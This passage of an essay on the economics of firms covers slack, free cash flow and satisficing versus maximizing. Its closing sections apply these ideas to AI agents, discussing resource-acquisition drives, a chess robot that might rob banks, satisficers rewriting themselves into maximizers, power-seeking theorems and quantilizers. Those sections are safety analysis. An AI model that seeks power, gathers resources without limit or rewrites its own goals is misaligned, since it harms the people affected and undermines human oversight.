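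The most serious doubt comes from *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker 2025), which reexamined research on these laws with newer methods for policies that start at different times in different places. It found little evidence that the laws had a consistent effect on firms. Lawyers had already argued that the laws added little protection because a board could adopt a "poison pill" when a raider appeared. Courts had approved this defense, which lets a board dilute a raider's stake by issuing cheap shares to all other shareholders. If the lawyers are right, the laws hardly changed managers' security, and the earlier study can't show what secure managers do.

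Giroud and Mueller studied the same laws in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2009) and found that wages and overhead rose only where competition was weak. This supports the quiet life hypothesis and is evidence on whether competition removes slack, but only if the laws had an effect.

### Unused resources as a reason to grow

Edith Penrose, by contrast, argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm almost always has resources it isn't fully using, and that these give it a reason to expand. Pitelis treats her book and Cyert and March's as the two major economic theories of how firms work internally.

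One cause of slack is that resources come in whole units. Suppose a drinks company has one machine that fills 60 crates an hour and another that labels 40. It can finish only 40 crates an hour, so the filling machine is idle a third of the time. If the company buys a second labeling machine, it can finish 60 crates, but the labeling machines are then idle part of the time. To keep both kinds fully busy, it needs two filling machines and three labeling machines, producing 120 crates an hour. If it also needs packing machines that handle 50 crates each, the smallest output that keeps everything busy rises to 600. Until the company reaches that level, each expansion leaves some machines partly idle, which gives it a reason to expand again.

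Managers are the other cause. Planning an expansion takes much of their time, but once the new plant runs smoothly, they have time to plan the next one and know more than they did before. Because new managers need experience before they are useful, a firm can grow only so fast without losing control. Penrose concluded that management limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can eventually become.

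Penrose assumed that managers look for profitable uses for the resources they have. Cyert and March's managers would probably leave the filling machine idle as long as the company met its targets, and might notice it only in a bad year. Growth from idle resources therefore depends on someone looking for a use for them when nothing is wrong.

### Managers who like to spend

In *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964), Oliver Williamson, a former Carnegie student, modeled managers who pursue their own interests as long as profit satisfies shareholders. They value some spending for its own sake, especially spending on staff, because a large staff brings them salary, status and security.

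Suppose each office employee costs 50 a year. The first adds 90 to income, the second 70, the third 55, the fourth 30, the fifth 10 and any others nothing. A profit maximizer hires three. Managers who like having staff and have slack of 300 can keep hiring until there are nine, which reduces the firm's profit by 260. If slack falls to 50, they can afford only a fourth. A profit maximizer would employ three in either case, so staff numbers that rise and fall with profits are a sign of the kind of managers Williamson describes. His case studies include companies that cut their office staff heavily when profits fell and went on producing much as before.

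Bertrand and Mullainathan group Williamson with economists who thought managers want large firms, and conclude that such theories fit their data badly. But the growth in head offices is close to what his model predicts. Such managers can spend only until profit falls to what shareholders will accept, so their spending limit rises with every improvement in the business.

### Jensen and free cash flow

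The financial economist Michael Jensen turned the argument into a theory of why companies overexpand. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) defines free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after paying for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to receive this cash, but managers would rather keep it because a larger company gives them more power and often more pay.

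Free cash flow and slack can differ widely. Suppose the example firm, with 1,500 left after production costs, has one project that costs 100 and is worth 120, and another that costs 200 and is worth 160. Its free cash flow is 1,400, because only the first project is worth doing. Its slack is 300, because the owners accept 1,200. After funding the first project, managers have 200 of slack left, which is enough to fund the second. If they do, shareholders lose 40 but still receive the 1,200 they accept.

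Jensen's remedy was debt. If the firm borrows heavily, gives the money to its shareholders and owes lenders 1,400 a year, managers have 100 left, enough for only the good project. Debt constrains managers more than dividends do, because missing interest payments can bankrupt a company, while cutting a dividend annoys shareholders. His main example was the oil industry, which earned huge sums after the price rises of the 1970s and spent too much of the money on exploration and on businesses it did not understand, such as retailing and office equipment.

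Both Jensen and the Carnegie group thought managers have resources nobody else has a firm claim to. Cyert and March saw this slack as what keeps a coalition together in a bad year, while Jensen saw it as a cost to the owners. Their disagreement is partly about whose goals count as the firm's.

### Firms that won lawsuits

Testing Jensen's theory is difficult because firms usually have more cash when their prospects are good, which is also when they ought to invest. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that received a large sum for reasons unrelated to their future. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost awards in lawsuits and kept eleven winners. Most of the cases concerned products the company no longer made or wrongs that had already ended. The median award, after tax and legal fees, was worth 22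 percent of the firm's assets. The largest, Pennzoil's from Texaco, was $2.31 billion.

The winners' businesses were mostly weak. The stock market typically valued them at about half the recorded cost of their assets, so the best use of the money was probably to give it to shareholders, but few firms did.

- The median firm spent only 6 percent of the award on extra investment in its existing operations.
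- It spent about as much as the whole award on buying other businesses within roughly three years.
- It raised its long-term debt, although it had just received a large amount of cash.
- It did not raise its dividend, and the shares it bought back came mostly from large outside investors who might have challenged the managers.
- Its top three executives together received extra pay worth 16 percent of the award.

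Some of the purchases were far outside the firms' experience. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. UNC, which had mined uranium, went into pilot training and turbine repair. Several firms sold or closed their new businesses within a few years. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than if it had put its investment money in the bank at 10 percent interest, though two other methods gave smaller losses, one close to zero.

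Besides expanding, these firms closed loss-making operations, which is expensive, and UNC got rid of about two-thirds of its assets. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that eleven firms are too few to support definite conclusions. Troubled companies that suddenly receive a fortune may also behave differently from healthy ones that build up cash slowly.

Blanchard and colleagues' explanation is that managers wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. Three firms made no significant acquisitions, and other companies absorbed all three within three years. The researchers suggest that a pile of cash attracts buyers, so a manager who wants to keep control has to spend it. This is close to the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. But these managers also wanted to keep their own jobs, so it is hard to say how much the firm as an organization contributed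 to the spending.

Fear of losing control may also explain why the two main studies in this debate seem to disagree. The managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had less reason to fear a takeover and opened fewer plants, while the lawsuit winners had more reason to fear one and bought companies. If this fear drives much of the expansion, managers with a surplus will expand the firm when they feel threatened and relax when they feel safe. No study discussed here tests this directly, and the doubts about the takeover laws apply to it too.

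### Saving the surplus or paying it out

Large firms also return a great deal of money to investors. DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, credit Jensen with transforming how financial economists think about dividends and share buybacks. They report that firms in the "distribution phase" of their lives, when they pay out cash, dominate American stock markets by value and earnings. Paying out cash looks like the behavior of organizations that have enough resources.

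Pressure from investors probably explains part of it. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, argues that Jensen influenced American business by helping to make the supervision of companies more efficient. Payouts made under that supervision are weak evidence of what managers would do if left alone. Shareholders can also put their dividends into other firms that are still expanding, so a payout limits what one firm acquires, but not necessarily what firms acquire altogether.

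Other firms save their surplus. In *The Savings of Corporate Giants*, Darmouni and Mota collected detailed data on the financial assets of the largest nonfinancial companies. Over about a decade, these companies' bond portfolios grew to at least the size of their holdings of cash and similar assets, mainly because they bought far more corporate bonds. Such a company may have stopped looking for new businesses, but it keeps acquiring resources because its existing business brings in more than it spends. Simon's organism rested after a meal partly because it could store only so much food, whereas a bond portfolio has no such limit.

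## Whether competition turns satisficing firms into maximizers

Many economists have argued that a firm whose managers save a surplus or spend it on staff will not last, because a rival that wastes nothing can charge less. On this view, the surviving firms behave like maximizers however their managers reach decisions, and satisficing limits acquisition only until competition drives out the firms that do it. The Carnegie group partly answered this argument with models that predicted what particular firms did.

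### Prices to the penny

Cyert, March and C. G. Moore studied one department of a large department store and wrote down the rules its buyer followed. The buyer wanted to reach a sales target and keep an average markup of 40 percent of the retail price. He estimated the coming season's sales from sales in the same months of the previous year, ordered part of the stock in advance, and reordered once early sales showed what customers liked.

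To price an ordinary item, he divided its cost by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost him $6 came to $10, so he charged $9.95. If it didn't sell, he took off a third and rounded down to the next price ending in 85 cents, $5.85.

The model predicted 188 of 197 regular prices to the cent, or 95 percent. It also predicted 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns correctly. An economist using textbook theory would have needed to know the demand for every item to attempt these predictions.

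This accuracy shows that the buyer followed rules, but the rules may have been good ones. Dividing cost by 0.6 gives the most profitable price if each 1 percent price increase reduces an item's sales by 2.5 percent. The model takes the 40 percent markup as given, so we can't tell from it whether the store found the best figure through long experience or copied its neighbors. It is also of little use for predicting whether the store would open another branch.

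### Two can companies in a computer

The other well-known test is a simulation by Cyert, March and Feigenbaum (1959), in *Models in a Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. It modeled the American can industry as a two-firm contest between American Can, the former near-monopolist, and its younger rival Continental Can. Augier and Prietula (2007), in *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model*, call it arguably the first computational model to build ideas about organizations into a substantial theory.

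Each simulated firm forecasts its rival's behavior, estimates demand and its own costs, and sets a profit goal based on past profits. It then looks for an output that meets the goal. If it finds none, it looks for cost savings, then raises its estimate of demand, and lowers the goal only if both fail. Cyert and colleagues compared the results with the two companies' actual market shares and profits from 1913 to 1956. They found the fit surprisingly good but did not regard it as validating the model. This caution was sensible because a model with many adjustable numbers can often be made to fit two fairly smooth series.

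Later researchers changed the rules of the original duopoly simulation. Tuckman and Holmblad (1972), in *A Modified Simulation of Cyert, Feigenbaum, and March's Duopoly Model*, found that when slack pushed costs up quickly, prices rose, output fell and both firms ended up with lower profit goals. Policies that encouraged expansion gave the newer firm a larger share of the market. Prietula and Watson (2000), in *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, simulated pairs of firms that differed in only one routine and found that firms quicker to react had higher costs. Their simulated industry matched five of eight facts that economists had established about markets with few sellers, and partly matched two more.

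These models cover very few firms. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* relies mainly on four case studies of decisions and the models of the department store and the can companies, along with some laboratory experiments. In his Nobel lecture, Simon admitted that research on decisions inside companies was still at the "natural history stage". He said researchers had collected many facts, nearly all consistent with the behavioral account, but did not know how to use them for a formal test.

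### The argument from survival

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms much as nature selects animals. Profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their managers intended. Milton Friedman took the idea further in 1953. When a firm happens to behave as a maximizer would, he wrote, it "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Otherwise it loses resources and needs outside help to keep going. Friedman concluded that economists can assume firms maximize, just as we can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming he knows the geometry.

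Suppose many firms sell the same product at 21, and a careful firm can make it for 20. A firm that employs an unnecessary assistant and delivers for free spends 22 per unit and loses 1 on each. It has to cut its costs or close, even if its managers have never compared the costs and benefits of an assistant.

If Friedman is right, competition would remove satisficing as a limit on acquisition, but not the falling price that keeps the maximizing firm in the example at 40 units. If every satisficer became a maximizer like that one, some firms would grow and others would shrink, but all of them would still stop acquiring resources at some point.

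Friedman's opponents and defenders often wanted to predict different things. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, compared the standard theory to a theory of how drivers overtake trucks. It predicts that fog will slow traffic and increase accidents, but not that any particular driver will slow down. The prediction also requires many cars, because if there are only three on the road, all their drivers may be confident enough not to slow down. By this reasoning, the department store model can be right about the prices a single buyer sets, and the textbook theory can also be right about how an industry responds to higher wages.

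Machlup's defense is strongest where many firms compete. He noted that even the best-known critics of the standard theory wanted to replace it mainly in industries with few firms and weak competition. Many of the largest companies operate in such industries, so his defense is weakest for the firms that control the most resources.

### Staying alive with less than the maximum

Simon replied that to survive, a firm only has to earn positive profits, which is much easier than maximizing them. If the example firm's owners are content with a profit of 1,200, the firm can survive at any output from 20 to 60 as long as no other firm enters its market.

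He also doubted that the standard theory had passed the tests its supporters cited. People buy less of a product when its price rises, as a maximizing consumer would. But the economist Gary Becker, a strong supporter of the standard theory, had shown that most other ways of choosing lead to the same result, because a higher price leaves people able to afford less. The department store's rule also gives the result the standard theory predicts, since an item's price rises when its cost does.

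Simon cited evidence from many industries that cost per unit stays about the same or keeps falling in the largest firms. In the textbook account of a competitive industry, a firm stops growing when its cost per unit starts to rise. If Simon was right, firms in those industries must stop growing for some other reason, such as a shortage of customers, managers or ambition.

### Firms that keep their routines

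The economist Sidney Winter examined what Friedman's argument requires in "Economic 'Natural Selection' and the Theory of the Firm" (1964). Competition can only select among the firms that exist, so some firms must already be behaving like maximizers. Those firms must keep the same habits, since a firm that stumbled on the best price last year may do something else this year. They must use their profits to expand, because otherwise the less profitable firms keep most of the market. And conditions must stay the same long enough for all this to happen, since the most profitable way to run a steel company when coal is cheap may be ruinous when coal is expensive.

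Competition may bankrupt badly run firms, but if inexperienced owners keep entering an industry as quickly as others go bankrupt, many of the firms in it at any moment will be making mistakes. A badly run large company may also drive out a well-run small one if its size gives it lower costs.

Winter later showed that satisficers can produce roughly the industry described in textbooks if a few firms keep trying new methods even when nothing is wrong. He and Richard Nelson developed this approach in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), comparing a firm's routines (its habitual ways of producing, pricing and hiring) to an animal's genes.

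In Nelson and Winter's best-known simulation, a firm keeps its production technique as long as it earns at least 16 percent on its capital. If it earns less, it looks for a similar but better technique or copies another firm. The simulated economy followed the broad path of American output, wages and capital from 1909 to 1949. Economists usually explained that path by assuming that firms maximize profits.

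Firms in Nelson and Winter's model satisfice when they choose techniques but not when they invest. After paying wages and dividends, they spend the rest of their income on new machinery. A firm earning a 20 percent return is satisfied and stops looking for better techniques, but it still grows faster than its struggling rivals. Nelson and Winter assumed this investment rule, but it shows that a theory can let firms satisfice and still have them expand for as long as they are profitable.

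### Why a firm that maximizes payouts eventually fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, made nearly every assumption that would favor the selection argument, including that managers calculate perfectly, and reached the opposite conclusion. They start with a firm whose earnings vary at random. Each year it adds its earnings to its capital and pays some money to its owners. It fails if its capital runs out.

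Suppose a firm starts with $100,000 and earns $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, so it loses money in about three years out of ten. If it pays its owners a fixed amount w each year, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where m is its average earnings, y is its starting capital and s is the variance of its earnings. The formula applies if w is less than m. If the firm pays out as much as it earns on average, or more, it is certain to fail.

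| Paid out each year | Kept each year, on average | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | 99.3% |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 91.8% |
| $8,000 | $2,000 | 63.2% |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | $0 | 0% |

A maximizing firm's behavior depends on how profit is defined. If the firm maximizes the value of its earnings, it never pays its owners anything, because each payment brings failure closer and adds nothing to earnings. The firm's money would keep growing, but the owners could never use it. Dutta and Radner found this unacceptable and defined profit as the value today of everything the firm will pay out.

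A firm that maximizes the value of payments to its owners has to weigh keeping each dollar against paying it out now. When the firm is close to failing, an extra dollar of capital is worth more than a dollar to the owners because it protects all the later payments. This protection shrinks as capital grows. Above a certain level, which Dutta and Radner call a barrier, the owners are better off taking the money, so the firm pays out everything above the barrier and nothing below it.

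With an interest rate of 5 percent, the barrier for the firm in the table is about $84,000. Its capital never rises above that, however long it prospers, so a run of losses is certain to use up that capital eventually and the firm will fail. The managers understand and accept this, because protecting the firm against failure would cost the owners more than it is worth to them.

Investors might still keep every other kind of firm out of business by refusing to fund it. In the model, they do so only if the market return equals the highest return any firm could offer. If investors can get 8 percent elsewhere, a firm that could pay 12 percent by maximizing payouts can offer them 8 percent and keep the difference as protection. Dutta and Radner think such firms are normal, since businesses differ in productivity.

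The last step is to assume that new firms start up every year. Firms that maximize payouts keep failing, so the number of them in business levels off, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps growing. Eventually, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers.

This could take a very long time, however. By the standard formula for this kind of process, the firm with the $84,000 barrier lasts about 120 years on average if it starts at the barrier. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the barrier drops to about $57,000 and the average life to 28 years. Suppose 100 firms start every year, of which 90 are maximizers that last 28 years on average and five of the other ten never fail. The number of maximizers levels off at about 2,500, and the permanent firms take about 500 years to outnumber them. Few industries have existed for that long, so the result works better as an objection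 to Friedman's reasoning than as a description of today's companies.

Dutta and Radner also mention ways their conclusion could fail. If rivals could copy the most productive business instantly and without limit, investors would fund only maximizers. If a firm could always raise new money on the same terms, it could go broke repeatedly and carry on. Takeovers could also remove managers who keep too much, though Dutta and Radner expect that expensive takeovers would only reduce such hoarding.

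### Selection for accumulation

The firm in the table that pays out $5,000 a year is a kind of satisficer, because its owners are content with that amount and leave the rest in the firm. It has a 92 percent chance of lasting forever, and if it does, its capital grows by about $5,000 a year without limit. The maximizer stops accumulating at $84,000. In this model, then, selection favors the satisficer over the maximizer and accumulation over restraint, even if the surviving firm does not aim to be rich.

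Survival alone doesn't require unlimited accumulation, though. By the same formula, a firm that let its capital grow to $200,000 and paid out everything above that would last about 44,000 years on average, so in any real market it would survive as well as a firm that never stopped accumulating. Selection in this model favors a cushion two or three times as large as the maximizer's, but a larger one adds almost no advantage. The calculation assumes that earnings always vary in the same way. A firm that expects worse surprises would need a larger cushion, and a cushion of any size might not save a firm whose product is becoming obsolete.

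Selection for growth is stricter, because it depends on how much of its earnings a firm reinvests as well as how much it earns. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One earns 12 percent a year on its capital and pays out two-thirds of that, while the other earns 8 percent and reinvests all of it. After 30 years the less profitable company is about three times as large. Most of their combined capital is then in the company that reinvested more, whatever its managers were trying to do. The other company's dividends could have financed new firms elsewhere, so this kind of selection may not increase the total resources that firms acquire.

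Rivalry can also favor size. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may improve its chances of survival by giving up some profit, if that hurts its maximizing rivals more. Suppose two firms share the example firm's market and each makes 27 units. The price is 46, and each earns 702. If one raises its output to 36, the price falls to 37, and its profit drops to 612 while its rival's drops to 459. If the less profitable firm is the one that closes, the firm that overproduced survives.

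If the rival instead responds by maximizing its own profit, it cuts its output to 22 and earns 484, while the larger firm earns 792, more than it did at the start. An owner might therefore want a manager who cares about sales as well as profit, because rivals will respond by producing less. Armstrong and Huck's survey, *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, covers the benefits of hiring managers with aims other than profit.

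Imitation pushes in the same direction. If each firm copies whichever earned more last year, and sometimes experiments, both end up making 40 units. The price is then 20, and neither earns a profit. The industry uses nearly 50% more inputs than it did when each firm made 27, though neither firm was aiming for that. Output stops rising at 40 units each because a firm that made a forty-first unit would lose more than its rival. There is therefore a limit to how far firms' targets can rise in this market.

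### What imperfect prices cost

If competition quickly eliminated mistakes, large companies in crowded industries should set prices close to the profit-maximizing level. But in "Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains" (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although incomes and competition vary widely from place to place. They estimated that the median chain earns about $16 million a year less than it would with the most profitable local prices.

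Differences in average prices between chains, by contrast, were broadly consistent with maximizing. The typical chain therefore seems to set about the right average prices but ignore differences among its own stores. People in the industry often attributed this to managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image. If a chain fears that customers will resent paying more in one town than in another, uniform prices may be more sensible than the estimate implies.

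Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023), in "More Than a Penny's Worth", studied prices that end in 99 cents at 25 American chains. Shoppers reacted to a one-cent rise from such a price as if it were a rise of more than 20 cents. The chains all used such prices, so they knew about the effect, but they priced as if it were much weaker. He calculated that this cost them 1 to 4 percent of their gross profits. The department store's buyer had a similar habit of ending his prices in 95 cents.

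These mistakes may survive competition because most chains make them. A loss that every rival shares puts no chain at a disadvantage, and Friedman's argument works only if at least one chain does better and takes customers from the rest. Some evidence, such as the research on takeover laws and the quiet life, suggests that strong competition reduces waste, but a loss of a few percent of profit can apparently persist for years in retailing.

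### Sixty-eight dollars to look at the market

The online market for computer parts on Pricewatch in 2000 and 2001 came closer to the competition economists imagine. The site listed sellers from cheapest to most expensive. The sellers were small, worked from bare offices and spent little or nothing on advertising. Most of their customers came through the site, so a seller's place on the list largely determined its sales.

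Ellison, Snyder and Zhang (2018), in *Costs of Managerial Attention and Activity as a Source of Sticky Prices*, tracked the sellers' prices for a memory module hourly for a year. A seller's place on the list could move several times a day as rivals changed their prices, but sellers waited about a week on average before changing their own. Entering a new price cost almost nothing, but Ellison and colleagues estimated that checking the market and deciding on a price cost a manager of the most prominent type of firm about $68.

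The study estimated the $68 by assuming that each manager used the best rule of thumb available and then working out which costs would make that rule worthwhile. A manager who didn't bother to look as long as sales were acceptable would produce a similar estimate without weighing the cost of looking. The study therefore can't settle whether these managers were satisficing or maximizing with search costs.

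Their simulations are more useful for judging how long the imperfection would last. When they made checking the market free and instead charged $68 to enter a price, the firm's profit rose substantially because its manager could see when a change was worth making. More automated pricing also raised profit substantially. The firms adopted it after the study period, and the limit set by managers' attention began to disappear.

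### What pricing software changed

Software can bring firms closer to maximizing without making them bigger. In "Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that appeared to have adopted it earned higher margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it, which suggests that the software weakened competition.

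In the example market, two competing firms together make 54 units and earn 1,404. If software led them to the price that is best for both, they would make 40 units and earn 1,600. They would use about a quarter fewer inputs, so their total resource use would rise only if they spent the extra profit on expanding elsewhere.

Airlines have used pricing software for decades, and one large American airline gave economists access to its data and internal models. Ali Hortaçsu, Olivia Natan and colleagues report in "Organizational Structure and Pricing" (2024) that its prices are inconsistent with a single rational decision maker. One department chooses the menu of fares, another forecasts demand, and a program uses both to decide which fares to offer. The prices make sense only in light of how the airline divides this work, much as Cyert and March would have expected. A faster program would still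 depend on the fares and forecasts the departments gave it.

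## Whether a limited goal removes the reason to acquire resources

A firm may stop growing because of a rival, a falling price, an objection from the production department or a manager who prefers a quiet life. An artificial agent might face none of these. If its designers gave it a limited goal, such as a profit of at least 1,200, only that goal would restrain it. Whether satisficing stops the agent from acquiring resources would then depend on whether a limited goal is enough by itself.

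### Why an agent with a modest goal might want more

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro uses "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He argues that one such drive is to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because more of these helps with almost any goal, and that an agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and so might rob banks. The robot would also want resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

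A chess robot can always play another game, but the goal of making 32 paperclips seems to have a natural end. Bostrom argued that an agent with this goal could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would be worth much less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) would keep checking as long as nothing else it could do was worth more. Similarly, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to calculate better plans for the planet and build stronger defenses.

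Caring less about the distant future would not necessarily stop such an agent from acquiring resources. It would discount the benefits of a spacecraft launched in 100 million years, but would also discount the resources needed for the launch by the same factor.

Bostrom's paperclip example assumes that the agent can never be completely certain of success, that more resources make it more certain, that it maximizes its chance of success, and that it gives up almost nothing to get the resources. Changing either of the last two assumptions can change the result.

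### Two agents that want at least 1,200

Suppose two artificial agents each run a copy of the example firm, and each aims to earn at least 1,200 this year. Each starts with a 5 percent risk of failing because of a strike, a fire or a sudden drop in demand. Cash, spare machines and extra suppliers reduce this risk, which halves each time an agent doubles its resources.

Two agents each aim for a profit of 1,200 and gain nothing from exceeding it. The risk minimizer chooses the plan with the highest chance of reaching 1,200, while the threshold agent accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance.

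| Doublings | Resources compared with the start | Risk of failure | Fall in risk from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25% | 1.25 points |
| 3 | 8 | 0.63% | 0.63 points |
| 4 | 16 | 0.31% | 0.31 points |
| 20 | About 1 million | 0.000005% | 0.000005 points |

The risk minimizer and the threshold agent have the same goal and differ only in how they decide. The risk minimizer always has a reason to acquire more resources, because another doubling always lowers the risk a little, while the threshold agent stops at once because its starting position already meets its threshold.

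If each doubling costs the equivalent of one percentage point of risk, the risk minimizer stops after two, since a third would lower the risk by only 0.63 points. If each costs a tenth of a point, it stops after five, with 32 times its original resources. But if the cost starts at one point and halves with every doubling, each doubling is worth two and a half times what it costs, and the risk minimizer never stops. Bostrom's prediction about space has this form, because he expects the cost of acquiring more to keep falling. A maximizer with a limited goal therefore stops when each doubling costs the same, but may not stop if the cost keeps falling.

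The threshold agent's stopping point depends on the chance of success it requires and on how long its goal lasts. If it required a 99 percent chance, it would have to double its resources three times, and each further tenfold cut in the risk it accepts would take ten times the resources. An agent with a 5 percent risk each year has a 36 percent chance of earning 1,200 in all of the next 20 years. To be 95 percent sure, it would need about 20 times its starting resources, and for a thousand years it would need nearly 1,000 times. If the goal had no end date and the yearly risk stayed constant, no fixed amount would be enough. Simon's organism faced the same problem with its risk of starving.

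Omohundro's argument that agents must become maximizers to avoid exploitation does not rule out the threshold agent. In his example, a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for tickets and get nowhere. The threshold agent's preferences are not circular. A rival could persuade it to give up its spare reserves, but only until its risk was back at 5 percent. Omohundro counts an agent as exploited if it loses resources without any benefit by its own values, and the threshold agent places no value on those reserves. If his argument did apply, it could turn the threshold agent into a risk minimizer, which already maximizes expected utility, but it would not give the agent a larger goal.

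### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent able to rewrite itself may not remain a satisficer. His example is an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips, and so is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten. It could work out a plan for this and carry it out. It could also turn itself into a maximizer and leave the work to its new self. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it should do at least as well:

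E(paperclips if a maximizer exists) ≥ E(paperclips if a satisficer exists)

If planning is hard and rewriting itself is easy, a satisficer can reach its target most easily by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong concluded that unless designers ban every version of this strategy, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. He made an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. In the example, the threshold agent could meet its standard by handing the firm over to a risk minimizer.

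The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that a satisficer has to do it. If its current plan is good enough, it has no reason to look for another. One of Armstrong's readers described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. She can reach her target by becoming a maximizer before the game starts, because she would then hold out for ten and could expect nine.

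However, Sally needs to change only one future choice, and firmly committing to refuse the nine paperclips would work as well as wanting more paperclips in general. Armstrong notes that a satisficer that judged whole plans in advance would refuse the nine anyway, so it would often act like a maximizer without rewriting itself.

Another reader pointed out that a target of nine paperclips could limit either the average or the actual number. An agent that only needs an average of nine would accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, because the average is ten. An agent that counts no paperclip after the ninth would rather have nine for certain, so it would not want to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would take the gamble. But it might still become the equivalent of the risk minimizer, so capping the number does not fully answer Armstrong.

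His argument also leaves out the order in which a satisficer considers its options. In the example firm, that order decided whether the managers settled on 20 units or 60. The threshold agent's rule allows it either to leave everything as it is or to build a risk minimizer, and it accepts whichever it considers first. If it builds the risk minimizer, the acquisition has no limit.

### Counting the goals that favor power

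A theorem about decision rules gives one way to estimate which option an agent will take without knowing its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) begins with the video game Pac-Man. The player can be caught by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost has the highest value in only two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives in the other four.

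Their theorem generalizes this count. Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as being caught, and B a larger one, such as the two fruits. Suppose that every goal that makes the agent favor A has n rearrangements of its values that make it favor B, and that no two goals share a rearrangement. Then among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many favor B as favor A. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule that meets this condition retargetable. They describe moving toward the larger set as seeking power, because a surviving player has more options than a dead one.

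The theorem covers some satisficers as well as maximizers, including satisficers that pick at random among the outcomes above a threshold. The next table compares three agents. The satisficers among them accept any outcome worth at least 5.

| Value of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Satisficer choosing at random | Satisficer considering the ghost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Ghost | Ghost or cherry | Ghost |
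| 10, 0, 5 | Ghost | Ghost or apple | Ghost |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | Ghost or cherry | Ghost |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | Ghost or apple | Ghost |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Cherry or apple | Cherry |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | Cherry or apple | Cherry |

Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer that chooses at random survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer, so being content with 5 does not make it less likely to stay in the game. The satisficer that considers the ghost first survives in only two of the six orders, because it accepts being caught whenever that is good enough. The theorem does not cover this agent. Cyert and March's managers, who start near what the firm already does, resemble it more than they resemble the random satisficer. A designer who wanted to limit a satisficer's resource acquisition could therefore make it consider shutdown, or doing nothing, first.

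Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which a player collects treasure from many rooms. There are far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about which screen the player ends on require leaving that room. An early learning algorithm, DQN, could not explore well enough to get out, so no change to its rewards could have made it leave. A later one, Go-Explore, can explore much more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that most reward settings would then produce agents that seek power.

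The results do not apply or are not worrying when an agent shares human interests, when its decision rule is not retargetable, or when the rule is retargetable only over the agent's immediate actions and not over final outcomes. The results also concern keeping options open, which is not quite the same as acquiring resources. An agent often needs resources to keep its options open, but the theorem does not specify how many.

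### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed a different way to restrain an agent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, which would ignore whether it caused a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and chooses at random from the top few percent.

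Suppose the base distribution consists of the plans that ordinary managers might propose for the example firm, and one in 10,000 of those plans is a disastrous grab for resources. A quantilizer that chooses from the best tenth is at most ten times as likely as the managers to pick any given plan, so its chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 1,000. If it chooses from the best hundredth, the chance is at most one in 100. In general, choosing from the best fraction q multiplies the managers' risk by at most 1/q.

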